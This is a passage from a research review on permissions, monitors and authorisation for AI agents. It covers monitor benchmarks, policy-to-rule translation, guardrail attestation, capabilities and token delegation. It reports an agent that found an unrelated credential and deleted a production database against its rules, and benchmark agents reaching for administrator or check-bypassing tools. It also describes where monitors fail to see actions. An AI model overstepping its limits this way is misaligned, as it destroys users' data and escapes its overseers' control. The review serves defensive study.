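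### What the 100% covers

For the main experiment, Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest for system administration and LinuxArena for software engineering. In the harmful runs, the agent pursued a harmful goal alongside its ordinary task. The researchers compared Tether with Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's Claude Code in which a language model reviews proposed commands. The reviewer was Claude Sonnet 5, first with its default rules and then with Tether's policy added to its instructions.

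| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

Most of Tether's advantage comes from MonitoringBenchHonest. On LinuxArena, Auto Mode with Tether's policy missed only 2 of 145 harmful runs and flagged 23 harmless ones, while Tether flagged 69. However, Auto Mode could give different verdicts on the same run, and it didn't detect harmful behaviour inside scripts when that behaviour wasn't visible in the command line.

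Of Tether's 74 false positives, 50 were blocked edits to protected system files that were not requested in the task, such as edits made while installing a package. Another 7 were blocked requests to servers not declared in the task. Sistla and colleagues consider these 57 denials correct, although a user might count a denial that made an installation fail as an error. The other 17 came from Tether's worst-case assumption. A command that searches the whole disk for a word opens every file, including secret ones, and Tether assumes that the agent has read them all.

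If one run in a thousand were harmful, Tether would block about 46 harmless runs for each harmful one. That is well below the roughly 400 for Kekatos and colleagues' approval rules, though the tasks were different. Tether may block a larger share of harmless runs on new tasks, because Sistla and colleagues refined the policy by trying it on benchmark runs until it no longer blocked too much harmless work.

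More importantly, all these figures come from runs Tether can handle. The researchers left out runs that depended on outside services they couldn't imitate, runs they couldn't replay to the end, and runs with actions Tether doesn't model. They report the last group only as percentages, and it isn't clear whether these are shares of all the runs they could replay or only of those outside the main experiment. Readers therefore can't work out from the paper how many runs were out of scope.

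| Why the run was out of scope | MonitoringBenchHonest | LinuxArena |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has to judge the content, such as whether a change to a program is malicious | 28.2% | 22.1% |
| The run uses background processes or databases | 36.3% | 71.5% |

Tether can stop the runs in the second row with stricter rules that forbid background processes and database connections. But the 4.7% false-positive rate was measured without those rules, and much ordinary work needs a database. The renewal agent, for example, couldn't change the customer's plan under these rules.

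So Tether blocked every harmful run in which it could model every action, which is a much narrower result than blocking every harmful run in the benchmarks. Its chance of blocking a harmful run picked at random from the benchmarks would be lower, by an unknown amount. Even within its scope, 344 runs without a miss are compatible with a true miss rate of almost 1%. Leaving out the other runs probably also favours Tether over Auto Mode, because a language model is most likely to help where someone has to judge the content. Sistla and colleagues suggest using the two kinds of monitor together.

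### Whether the property is what people wanted

The benchmarks had no security policy, so Sistla and colleagues had to decide what to forbid. Their seven invariants cover things like secrets, protected files and network destinations. An agent can deliberately write bad code in a file it is allowed to edit without violating any of them.

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of gap for agents that write to a database. Its guard checks a declared list of safety conditions in the same database operation that makes the change. In the renewal, it could check that the subscription is still active at the moment the plan changes, so a cancellation a second earlier would block the update. In 3,520 scripted trials on the declared conditions, the guard let no unsafe write through. The researchers then tried five hazards that the list didn't cover, and all five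 got through even though the guard worked exactly as specified.

### Rules translated from ordinary language

Most companies write their policies in prose, and someone has to turn the prose into rules that a monitor can apply. Language models can now do this quickly. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) measured how often the translation goes wrong.

A small open model, Gemma 4 26B, translated the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench, a successor to the τ-bench customer-service tasks, into candidate rules. The model could only fill in a template, choosing a condition from a fixed list and naming the tools it applied to. Ordinary code then checked whether each rule could work with the available tools, and found structural faults in 29 of the 79 airline candidates and 7 of the 53 retail candidates.

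One clause of the retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so the agent could never have helped any customer. When Yu and colleagues turned off all the checks for a separate batch of candidates, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not work.

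These checks don't establish that a rule means the same as the sentence it was translated from. A telecom policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The translated rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time one should be sent. The rule passed every structural check. Yu and colleagues found the error by applying the rule to recorded runs of an unrestricted agent, where it would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

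A replay like this finds rules that block too much, but it can't find a missing rule, because a missing rule never blocks anything. The model produced candidate rules for only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy. Even so, the rules cut the share of state-changing calls that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% on airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% on retail tasks. Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 fell under two clauses that no translated rule covered.

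Yu and colleagues counted violations with a second, handwritten set of rules, which also contained mistakes. An audit showed that this set had missed violations of the same two retail clauses, and correcting it raised the measured retail violation rate from 3.3% to 6.9%. In another case, the translated and handwritten rules both forbade a cabin upgrade on a basic-economy ticket, which the policy allows, so comparing the two sets could not reveal the error.

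*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) uses more human review. A language model drafts logical formulas from the policy, and the researchers then go through the policy clause by clause, correcting formulas and adding missing ones. This took a few hours for each of three benchmarks and produced 98 formulas. Before the agent acts, it writes a plan, and an automatic prover checks every path through the plan against the formulas, much as CaMeLoT does. A monitor then checks each tool call as the agent works.

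Across 207 tasks and four models, no run under Soteria violated a formula, while no other method avoided violations in more than 93% of runs. The agents also completed more tasks under Soteria. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88.0% of airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56.0% under the best alternative, though at more than twice the cost per task.

The plans seem to help mainly with finishing the task, while the monitor provides the guarantee. On the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, proving properties of the plans reduced violations only from 13 to 10, because the agent didn't always follow its plan and some plans never passed the check. Adding the monitor reduced violations to zero.

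Soteria's 100% means every run complied with those 98 formulas. In the paper, He and colleagues report that they were still correcting wrongly encoded formulas and adding missing ones while they audited the results, so their initial review hadn't caught everything. At least one published formula looks too weak. It lets the agent cancel any insured booking, but an example plan in the same paper also requires the customer to have a health or weather reason. Yu and colleagues, working from the same airline policy, also mention a limit on the reasons insurance covers. Under Soteria's formula, an agent could cancel an insured booking because the customer had changed her mind, and the run would count as compliant.

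Researchers have proposed ways to catch such errors. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) separates coverage, which requires a rule for every relevant requirement, from faithfulness, which requires every rule to match its requirement. To test faithfulness, a model that hasn't seen the original sentence restates the formal rule in ordinary language, and the system compares the two. This would probably have caught the inverted rule about overdue bills, but it may not help when the original sentence is ambiguous and the model misreads it the same way twice.

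Such tests are apparently not yet common. According to *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), developers usually check only the form of translated rules, if they check them at all. A translation system can also weaken a rule without anyone noticing. The system for in-car assistants described in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) drops the enforceable part of a rule when it can't validate the arguments of the required action, so the rule becomes only advice to the model. A company using such a system would need to know which of its rules are still enforced.

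### Showing an outsider that the check ran

All the evidence described so far is meant for the people who run the monitor. If the customer's bank wants to know whether the company applies its payment rule, it can ask for the company's records, but it has to trust that they are accurate. Hardware attestation can partly replace that trust.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a system of this kind for OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The safety check, or guardrail, runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest. When the program loads, the environment computes a hash $m$ of its code, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a line. The agent itself loads afterwards and stays private. For an input $x$ and a response $r$, the environment signs a document that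 contains $m$ and

$$d = \mathrm{Hash}(x, r)$$

The outsider needs the guardrail's published source code and the hardware platform's public key. The outsider checks the signature with the key, hashes the published code and compares the result with $m$, and hashes the input and response and compares the result with $d$. If everything matches, that exact guardrail program produced that response from that input. In tests, the check detected all 10 changes to the guardrail's code and all 200 changes to the signed document or the response.

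The outsider still has to trust the hardware provider, which was Amazon in this experiment. The document also doesn't show that the guardrail is effective. One guardrail in the study, a language model that screens for unsafe content, caught only 54% of unsafe examples. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise this kind of proof as proof of safety. They also point out that a dishonest developer can study the published guardrail and look for ways around it.

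An attestation also covers only the action it accompanies. If the renewal agent could reach the payment service by a second route, it could make charges without attestations, and a check of the attested charges would still find no problems. The payment service could prevent this by refusing any charge without a valid attestation.

The overhead is moderate. Running inside the trusted environment made responses and checks 25% to 38% slower, and each attestation took about a tenth of a second. The server cost 19.2 cents an hour instead of about 1 cent, mainly because the trusted environment needs much more memory. That is about $140 a month, which a company that handles payments could easily afford.

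*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes a system for agents on shared supercomputers that attests to whether an agent's observed actions stayed within the limits of its authorised job. This is closer to what an outsider wants to know than an attestation to the code, but the system, like Tether, depends on observing all the relevant actions.

A zero-knowledge proof could let the company show that a charge satisfied its policy without revealing the policy's private inputs, such as the customer's records. The bank would check the proof mathematically, so it would not need to trust the company, the hardware or a chip maker.

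The time needed to produce a proof depends heavily on how general the system is. *Prezta* (2026) runs a general-purpose program inside a virtual machine that generates proofs, and takes about 28 seconds to prove an authorisation decision for most of the policies in its tests. A special method for checking digital signatures might reduce that to about 7 seconds. A proof of concept in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) takes about a third of a second and produces a proof of 805 bytes, but the time should grow as policies become more complex.

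Even 28 seconds might be acceptable for an annual renewal, but not for a coding agent that makes hundreds of calls. Both figures are for fixed rules, and a guardrail that is itself a language model requires far more computation. Jin and colleagues chose trusted hardware partly because they consider zero-knowledge proofs too computationally demanding for AI models.

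## Permission and authority

Suppose the company gives the renewal agent permission to edit one file, a short script that calculates renewal discounts. Every night, a billing job runs that script and charges customers, using its own credentials, which cover every stored card. If the agent rewrites the script, the billing job will charge whatever amounts the new version produces, so the agent can in effect charge every customer. A monitor on the agent's own payment calls would not detect this, because the agent makes no such calls.

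*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) uses "permission" for what a program may do directly, and "authority" for all the effects it can cause, including those through other programs. In the paper's example, Alice may read a system file and Bob may not, but Alice sends Bob copies. Bob then has authority to read the file without having permission. If Alice stopped sending copies, he would lose that authority even though nobody had changed a permission. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposes formal definitions of both terms for a small programming language.

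Authority therefore depends on how other programs behave. The company could change the billing job so that it reads a single percentage from the file and rejects anything above 20. The agent's permission would stay the same, but at worst it could give everyone 20% off. If nobody knows how the other programs behave, the company can assume the worst about them and look only at which paths exist. According to Miller and Shapiro, this can reliably show that an agent cannot cause an effect, but otherwise it shows only that the agent might be able to.

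A permission's scope can limit the resource, operation, arguments, purpose and period. Here, a scope of one operation on one file, which is about as narrow as a scope gets, still gave the agent authority over every card.

### Least privilege

The standard advice on permissions comes from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975). Its principle of least privilege is that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error, and leaves investigators fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege. A related principle is to refuse access unless a rule explicitly grants it, because people quickly notice a mistaken refusal but may never notice mistaken access.

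Miller and Shapiro point out that "privilege" here could mean either permission or authority. The agent with the discount script satisfies least permission if its task is to edit discounts, but it is far from satisfying least authority.

They also show that the way a program receives its inputs affects how much access it needs. The Unix command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives `cp` two file names. `cp` must be able to open any file the user might name, so it needs access to all of the user's files. The command `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` has the same result, but the user's shell opens the two files first and passes only those to `cat`. In practice `cat` also runs with all of the user's access, but it doesn't need that access for this job.

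Most agent tools work like `cp`, which takes file names and so needs access to any file the user might name. The renewal agent's payment tool takes a customer number, so it needs access to every customer's card. The software that starts the run could instead look up customer 4417 and give the agent a payment tool that works only on that customer's card.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The operators had given the compiler permission to write to a system directory so it could record usage statistics there, and that directory also held the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the debugging output file, and the compiler overwrote the records.

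The compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own licence to write in the directory, and it had no way to specify which one applied to each file. Hardy rejects having the compiler check file names, because the directory held other sensitive files and some users might have good reasons to write there. Tymshare added a way for the compiler to choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

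An agent can easily end up in the compiler's position. Say a customer writes, "Please renew my plan, account 5120," but account 5120 belongs to someone else. The customer has no permission to charge the card on that account, but the agent does, through the company's payment credentials. If the agent copies the account number from the email, the wrong person pays. This can happen even if the email contains no hidden instructions, and a limit of 1,500 dollars per charge would not prevent it.

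In *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and Lee (2025) trace this kind of problem to the usual design, in which an agent runs as a single principal that can call any tool at any time. Like CaMeL, their system splits the agent in two and restricts the part that handles untrusted data. On AgentDojo, their system raised the share of tasks that the agent completed securely from 27.84% to 55.67%. No attack succeeded, but a large share of tasks still went unfinished.

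### Access lists and capabilities

Hardy's solution was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that authorises its holder to use the object named in it. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would hold its own capability for the statistics file. Each capability identifies a file and authorises writing to it, so the compiler can't apply its own permission to the user's file by mistake. A user with no right to the billing file couldn't pass the compiler a capability for it.

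Most systems use access lists instead. An access list belongs to a resource and names the principals that may use it. A small table for the company shows how the two relate.

| | Card of customer 4417 | Card of customer 5120 | Discount script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal agent | Charge | None | None |
| Billing job | Charge | Charge | Run |
| Billing engineer | None | None | Edit |

Each column is an access list and each row is a list of capabilities. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that the two differ in use, although they seem to hold the same information. Under an access list, a program names a resource and the system separately checks whether the program may use it. That separation caused the compiler's mistake. Access lists also need a fairly stable set of principals, so in practice they name user accounts rather than individual runs of a program.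 Every renewal would run under one account, with permission for every customer that any run might serve, whereas a capability can be given to a single run.

An access list, though, lets the company see who has access and withdraw that access by deleting a name. Saltzer and Schroeder warn that the holder of a capability may copy it and pass it on, and that finding all the copies is hard.

Miller and colleagues show that the company can at least withdraw a capability. The company gives the agent a capability for a forwarder, a small program that passes requests on to the payment service, and keeps the switch that turns the forwarder off. If the agent has given its capability to a sub-agent, turning off the forwarder cuts off both at once, though the company still doesn't learn who holds copies.

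The API tokens that many agents use combine weaknesses of both. Anyone who finds a token can use it, as with a ticket, but it doesn't identify a particular resource. The request specifies the customer or database separately, so the holder can still use the token on the wrong one.

### Whether a right can leak

The table of permissions changes as people and programs create accounts, share files and delegate tasks. In 1976, Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman asked whether anyone can determine in advance that no person or program will ever gain a permission it shouldn't have.

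Let $M_0$ be the table at the start, and let $M_i$ be the table after $i$ commands, where a command might be "if Alice owns a file, she may let Bob read it". A right $r$ can leak if some sequence of commands puts it into a cell that lacked it:

$$\exists\, n \ge 1,\ c_1,\dots,c_n,\ s,\ o:\quad r \notin M_{n-1}[s,o] \ \text{ and } \ r \in M_n[s,o]$$

They proved that no general procedure can answer this question for every set of commands and every starting table. The proof uses the table to imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a general-purpose computer. The cells store the machine's memory, the commands carry out its steps, and the right leaks exactly when the machine halts. A procedure that could always detect leaks would therefore also tell us whether any program halts, which is impossible.

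According to Miller and Shapiro, the result means that it is easy to design a set of commands for which the question is undecidable, though people often take it to mean that the question is never decidable. They cite three protection systems for which researchers have shown that it is decidable. The question is decidable in the well-known take-grant model, where rights spread only through a few fixed rules and a fast algorithm gives the answer. It is also decidable if each command makes only one elementary change to the table, or if commands never create new principals or resources. In the last case there are only finitely many possible tables, so a program can check them all.

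A company with many agents should keep its rules for passing on permissions simple. If an agent can pass on only permissions it already holds, and only to sub-agents it creates, no chain of sub-agents can end up with more permissions than the first agent had. But these rules limit only permissions, and the agent that rewrites the discount script gains authority over every card without changing the table.

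### Delegation from a person to an agent

When the employee asks for the renewal, some of her rights have to reach the agent. Ideally they would shrink at each step.

| Holder | What it may do | Until |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | Read any customer's record, change plans, charge up to 5,000 dollars, send email | She leaves the job |
| Renewal agent | For customer 4417 only: read the record, change the plan, make one charge of 1,200 dollars, send one email | 11:00 |
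| Email sub-agent | Send one email to the address on file | 10:15 |

The company issues a token to the agent at 10:00, and the agent obtains a narrower one for a sub-agent that writes and sends the email. If $R$ is the set of things the employee may do and $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the scopes of the two tokens, the sub-agent may do only

$$R \cap S_1 \cap S_2$$

so a mistake in one scope can't give the sub-agent anything that the employee lacks. The hosting company Railway applies this rule to apps that act for its users. If an app requests administrator access but the user is only an ordinary member, Railway gives the token member-level access.

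The rule fails if a token does not act for a particular person. A Railway workspace token, for example, acts as the whole workspace, so limits on which projects an individual may see don't apply to it. Railway tells customers to treat the token as equivalent to administrator access. Similarly, Microsoft's July 2026 guidance on agents describes teams that never settle whether an agent acts under its own identity, a user's or a mix of the two. After an incident, the logs may record which tool the agent called but not who authorised the call.

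Expiry and revocation both end a delegation. At Railway, a user can withdraw an app's access at any time. The app then can't renew its access, but its existing token may keep working for up to an hour. If the renewal agent used such a token, the employee could withdraw access at 10:05 and the agent could still make charges until 11:00. Shorter token lifetimes reduce this delay. The payment service can also reduce it by checking every token with the issuer, but this slows each call. Railway's ordinary API tokens stop working as soon as someone deletes them, but someone must first realise that a token needs to be deleted.

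A company can express only as much of the table above as its technology allows. OAuth is the standard way for a person to let an app act on an account without handing over the password. It describes access with scopes, which are usually short labels. Railway offers viewer, member and admin levels for workspaces and projects, and the user picks which projects to share. Such labels can't express "one charge of 1,200 dollars" or "only for this renewal". An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests can carry details like an amount and a payee, but only if the service supports it.

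OAuth token exchange covers delegation from an agent to a sub-agent. The agent presents its token to the issuer and receives a new one, which can record both the employee and the program acting for her. Under the standard, the issuer decides whether the new token grants narrower permissions.

Some tokens can only be narrowed. In macaroons, a design that Google researchers published in 2014, the service starts with a secret key $K$ and a token identifier, and each holder can add a condition $c_i$:

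$$t_0 = \mathrm{HMAC}(K, \mathit{id}), \qquad t_i = \mathrm{HMAC}(t_{i-1}, c_i)$$

HMAC is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The agent adds the condition "email only", computes $t_1$, and gives the sub-agent $t_1$ and the condition but not $t_0$. The sub-agent can add more conditions, but it can't remove the first one, because it can't recover $t_0$ from $t_1$. The service holds $K$, so it can recompute the chain and check every condition. The agent doesn't have to contact the issuer. But the service can enforce only conditions it is built to check, and to enforce "one charge only" it must also keep count of the charges.

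Proposals for authenticated delegation add signed credentials that link a user, a particular agent and the limits of the task, so an outside service can tell whom the agent represents. These credentials don't determine what the instruction "renew for a year" allowed the agent to choose.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) builds its authorisation rules on OAuth. For example, when an agent's software contacts Railway's MCP server without a token, the server rejects the request and points to a document that identifies the login service. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which workspaces and projects to share, and the software receives a short-lived token. The 2025 versions of MCP's rules required each token to be issued for one server and barred that server from forwarding it to another service, which prevents one type of confused deputy problem. MCP leaves limits on amounts, customers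 and purposes to each server's developer.

### Permissions that combine

Suppose the company has three agents. A support agent can write notes in customer records, an approval agent reads the notes and can approve charges above 1,500 dollars, and the renewal agent can make any approved charge. Each permission looks reasonable on its own, but together they let the support agent start a payment even though it has no permission to use a card. If it writes, by mistake or because an outsider tricked it, that a customer has agreed to a 4,800-dollar plan, the approval agent might approve the charge and the renewal agent might then make it.

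Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to find such chains before anyone deploys the agents. It draws an arrow from agent $U$ to agent $V$ if $U$ can write something that $V$ reads, or if the two can exchange messages, provided that the link crosses a large enough distance in the organisation. An agent's reach then includes the actions of every agent it can get to by following arrows, roughly

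$$\mathcal{A}_{\mathrm{reach}}(U) = \bigcup_{V:\ U \leadsto V} \mathcal{A}(V)$$

where $\mathcal{A}(V)$ is the set of actions open to $V$ and $U$ itself is included.

The distance between two resources depends on where their branches meet in a tree of the organisation. If they meet at depth $D$, the distance is

$$d = F \cdot 2^{-(2D+1)}$$

where $F$ ranges from 1 to 2 and is higher for more sensitive resources. Customer notes in the support department and price lists in the finance department meet only at the top of the company, where $D = 0$, so their distance is between 0.5 and 1. Two resources that meet at the level of a single department have a distance between 0.125 and 0.25. A company that set its threshold at 0.5 would therefore see only the links that cross departments. The arrow from the support agent to the renewal agent would appear if the renewal agent reads both the notes and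 the price list.

Parisel illustrates the method with an example but doesn't test it on a real company. An arrow in the graph means only that influence is possible. The method treats any messaging link as two-way, because a sub-agent's answer can influence the agent that asked. This is sensible, but if most agents in a company can message each other, nearly every agent may appear to reach every other one. The graph would then not help much in deciding what to fix.

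A single agent can have the same problem if it holds several tools that are harmless only when used separately. Microsoft recommends reviewing the combined permissions and separating read roles from write roles. It also recommends that every service recheck permissions on every call. This would stop a call with an expired token but not the $4,800 charge, because every call in that chain is permitted.

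### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, an AI coding agent using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the next day, before anyone had recovered the data. Railway, which hosted the database, gave its own account a few days later in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

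The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage. It found a Railway token in an unrelated file and sent a single request, and Railway deleted the volume that held the production data.

| | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| What the token allowed | Any operation, including deleting volumes | Everything in the account, the broadest access available |
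| What the work needed | A fix in staging; Crane had made the token to manage web domains | Less access than the token gave |
| Where the backups were | In the deleted volume; the newest other copy was three months old | Railway also kept disaster backups offsite |
| What Railway recovered | Nothing after 30 hours, according to the first post | All of the data |

The differences in the last row come more from timing than from disagreement. Crane had first restored the three-month-old copy. On the Sunday, he wrote that Railway's chief executive had got the data restored within 30 minutes of learning of the problem, and the chief executive confirmed this (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*).

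What happened to the backups is a little less clear. Railway had warned in its documentation since at least February that wiping a volume deletes its backups, which supports Crane's account. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard, and he mentions the offsite copies but doesn't say which copy Railway used for the recovery. Either way, PocketOS got its data back because of copies or procedures that its founder didn't know about and could not have counted on.

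The main disagreement is whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens had no limits by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including one for a single environment, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Railway seems to be right about environments and resources, while Crane seems to be right about operations. Railway's *Public API*, as of December 2026, lists tokens for an account, a workspace or a single environment, but none limited to managing domains.

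A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion. But Crane had made the token to manage domains, and customers presumably use domains that point to production. The narrowest token for that job would have covered the production environment and might well have allowed the same deletion.

Nobody had given the agent permission to delete production data, but it could read files on a developer's machine and run commands. One of those files contained the token, which gave the agent authority over everything in the Railway account. Abdelwahab writes that the API carried out the request as it would have for an automated script. The agent's written rules against destructive actions didn't stop it. Its later "confession" to breaking them is weak evidence of why it acted, for the same reasons that other written reasoning is.

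A review that listed only what people had deliberately granted to the agent would have found no problem with the company's permissions. To establish the agent's authority, reviewers would have had to search the machine for credentials and check what each one could be used to do. Part of the danger was already known, because a Railway employee had told another customer that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent, unlike those in the dashboard, in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), about a deletion on 13 April.

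Railway has since added a 48-hour delay to API deletions, according to its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). Railway also recommends its MCP server, which leaves no tokens on disk and lets the user choose which projects an agent can reach. Abdelwahab writes that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. This is true at most for what the agent does through the server, because an agent that can also read files and run commands could still find and use an old account token on the same machine.

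## Setting the scope of a task

The narrow token for the renewal agent covered one customer, one charge of $1,200 and one email. Someone had to know these details before the agent started, but the employee had written only "renew for a year", and the price was in a record the agent had not read yet.

Ordinary apps rarely raise this problem. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an Android app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and others can check that list against the code. An agent has no fixed code to check, and its job changes with every request. In their example, a user tells a browser agent to comment "we're done" on a numbered issue on the software site GitLab. The only access the agent needs in the account is to open that issue and write in its comment box.

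The user then asks for a summary of the same issue, so the scope has to change. The system could erase the agent's context and work out a new scope, which is secure but loses what the agent has learned. Otherwise, it has to work out the new scope while the context still contains text that outsiders wrote.

A scope also has several parts. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, which arguments the agent may use, how much of the tool's result reaches the model, and how much authority a sub-agent receives. A person or a system has to set each part, and any method of setting them can allow too much or too little.

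| Who sets the scope | When | Too much | Too little |
|---|---|---|---|
| An administrator assigns a fixed role | Before any task | The agent can charge every customer's card | The role has no refund tool, so the agent can't credit the unused months of the old plan |
| A developer writes rules | Before deployment | A $1,500 limit allows a $1,450 charge for a $1,200 plan | The same limit blocks a customer's legitimate $1,800 plan |
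| A model infers a policy | When the request arrives | The policy allows email to any address | The policy leaves out the lookup that gives the price |
| A person approves the action | As the agent acts | The employee approves a charge to the wrong customer | The employee is away and the subscription lapses |

The review recommends judging any such mechanism by its false denials and the burden on users as well as by the attacks it prevents.

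### Fixed roles

Noyan writes in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that companies typically configure an agent with credentials for every tool its role might ever need. This is simple to administer, but the agent holds all that access during every task. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) recommends role-based access but warns that agents chain actions across systems without anyone approving each step, so one misconfigured permission may do more damage than it would in an ordinary automated account. Noyan would use the role only as an upper limit on access and have a classifier narrow that access for each task.

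Users meet a similar arrangement when they connect a chatbot to their email and approve a fixed set of permissions once. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng et al., 2025) compared the permissions that ChatGPT and Claude requested for such connections with the smallest set the offered tools needed. Six connections requested more permissions than necessary. ChatGPT's Gmail connection requested permissions covering 50 operations when 32 would have been enough, and could modify and delete emails although it was advertised as only reading them. Claude requested no extra permissions for Gmail, but its Google Drive connection included an optional permission to modify and delete files. The companies may have changed these settings since late 2025.

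### What agents do with permissions they don't need

Excess permissions would matter less if agents ignored them. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (June 2026) tested whether agents do, using a benchmark called ToolPrivBench. Each of its 544 simulated scenarios has a task and six tools, each able to complete the task alone. Three tools are ordinary, and the others are more powerful than the task requires. For example, to enroll a student in a course, the agent could use the registrar's normal process or an administrator's tool that skips the checks.

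The first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary error, such as "service unavailable", and a second call succeeds. The powerful tools always work on the first call. The agent has five turns. Yang and colleagues count a run as over-privileged if the agent uses a powerful tool before it has tried all three ordinary ones.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for the small model Qwen3-8B, 33.3% for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, 9.7% for GPT-5.2 and 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Tool errors caused most of GPT-5.2's cases. In 5 scenarios it chose a powerful tool first, in 13 it did so after one ordinary tool had failed, and in 35 it did so after two had failed. Most models were most likely to use administrator access or bypass a safety check, and least likely to pick a tool that affected more users or systems than necessary.

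Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably lower its over-privileged rate. One such method cut Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9 to 6.7, while its over-privileged rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This makes sense because none of the tasks used to measure that rate is harmful, so the model has no reason to refuse them.

Prompting models to use the least powerful tool that would suffice, and to retry before escalating, helped, but less after tools had failed. Training aimed at the problem worked better. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned small models on examples of careful tool choice, then used reinforcement learning to reward them for finishing with ordinary tools. The rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0% for Qwen3-8B, and to 18.9% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model. Their scores on general tests barely changed.

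These rates understate the problem somewhat. They don't count an agent as over-privileged if it tries each ordinary tool once and then uses the administrator's tool, even though a second try with any ordinary tool would have worked. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) reran the scenarios on eight models in October and counted these delayed cases separately. It also tested adding a label to each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 9/10".

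The table gives results with no help, with the least-privilege instruction, and with both the instruction and the labels. "Early use" is Yang and colleagues' measure, and "clean finish" means the agent completed the task without using any powerful tool.

| Model | Early use: no help | Instruction | Both | Clean finish: no help | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6% | 29.8% | 16.2% | 6.4% | 11.0% | 12.7% |
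| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 9.9% | 2.9% | 18.8% | 39.5% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 3.9% | 1.7% | 5.5% | 19.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 50.9% | 68.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 11.9% | 30.0% | 20.0% |

Labels alone mostly made agents wait longer before escalating. They halved Qwen3.5-397B's early use, to 19.1%, but its clean finishes rose only from 18.8% to 21.5%. The content of the labels mattered, since labels giving each tool's response time did not reduce early use in any of the eight models.

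Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the opposite problem. Without help, it completed only 19.9% of the tasks by any means, because it usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. The benchmark counts this as a failure because retrying is always safe there. In the renewal, a charge can go through despite an error, so stopping before a second charge might well be right.

Newer models may do better, but the company can avoid relying on their choices by not giving the agent powerful tools it doesn't need.

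### Policies written by developers

Removing tools isn't enough to limit the renewal agent, because it needs to charge a card. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common frameworks for building agents and found that they control which tools an agent can use but don't, by default, authorise each call. The developer has to add rules about the arguments in a call.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, offer a compact format for such rules:

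$$E\ \ t\ \ \text{when}\ \{e_1, e_2, \dots\},\ \ \text{fallback}\ f$$

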